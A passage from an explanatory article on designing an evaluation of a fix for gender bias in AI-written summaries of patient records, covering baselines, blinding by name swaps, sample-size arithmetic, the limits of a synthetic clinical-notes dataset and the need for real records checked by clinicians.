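The test should compare the fix with both the unmodified model and simpler alternatives. One alternative is an instruction to include every diagnosis, fall and care need, with no mention of fairness. Another is blinding, which here means replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones, then restoring them in the finished summary. As in triage, blinding would not suit records in which the patient's sex affects the meaning of a test result.

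Researchers should report each group's omissions before and after the fix, because a fix could close the gap by making Mr Hall's summary as vague as Mrs Hall's. They also need enough records. Suppose each record has five essential facts, the model omits 20% of them, and it writes one summary of each version. Chance alone then gives the gap for a single record a standard deviation of:

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 5) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points

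With 617 records, the margin of error is about 2 points for the average gap and about 3 points for the change in the gap after a fix, because the gaps before and after are both uncertain. With 70 records, the margin for the change is about 8 points, which is too wide to detect most plausible improvements. Summarising each record several times reduces this noise but doesn't show how the fix would work on other patients' records.

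That makes the public data useful mainly for a pilot. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) released records of 70 invented hospital patients, each with about 20 to 50 notes. The records are much longer than Rickman's texts, and researchers can share them without risking anyone's privacy. But GPT-4o wrote the notes and no clinician has reviewed the released version, so they may lack the gaps and loaded wording of real records.

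The main test therefore needs real records, preferably from at least two hospitals that write notes differently, because Nguyen and Tan's edit failed when only the layout of the text changed. To avoid circular evaluation, neither the people who judge the summaries nor any model that helps them should have had a part in choosing the fix.

Swaps also cannot reveal what the original notes left out. If doctors wrote less about women's pain, a model could summarise both versions of every record equally well and still understate women's needs. To check for this, clinicians would have to reassess a sample of real patients and compare their findings with the summaries.
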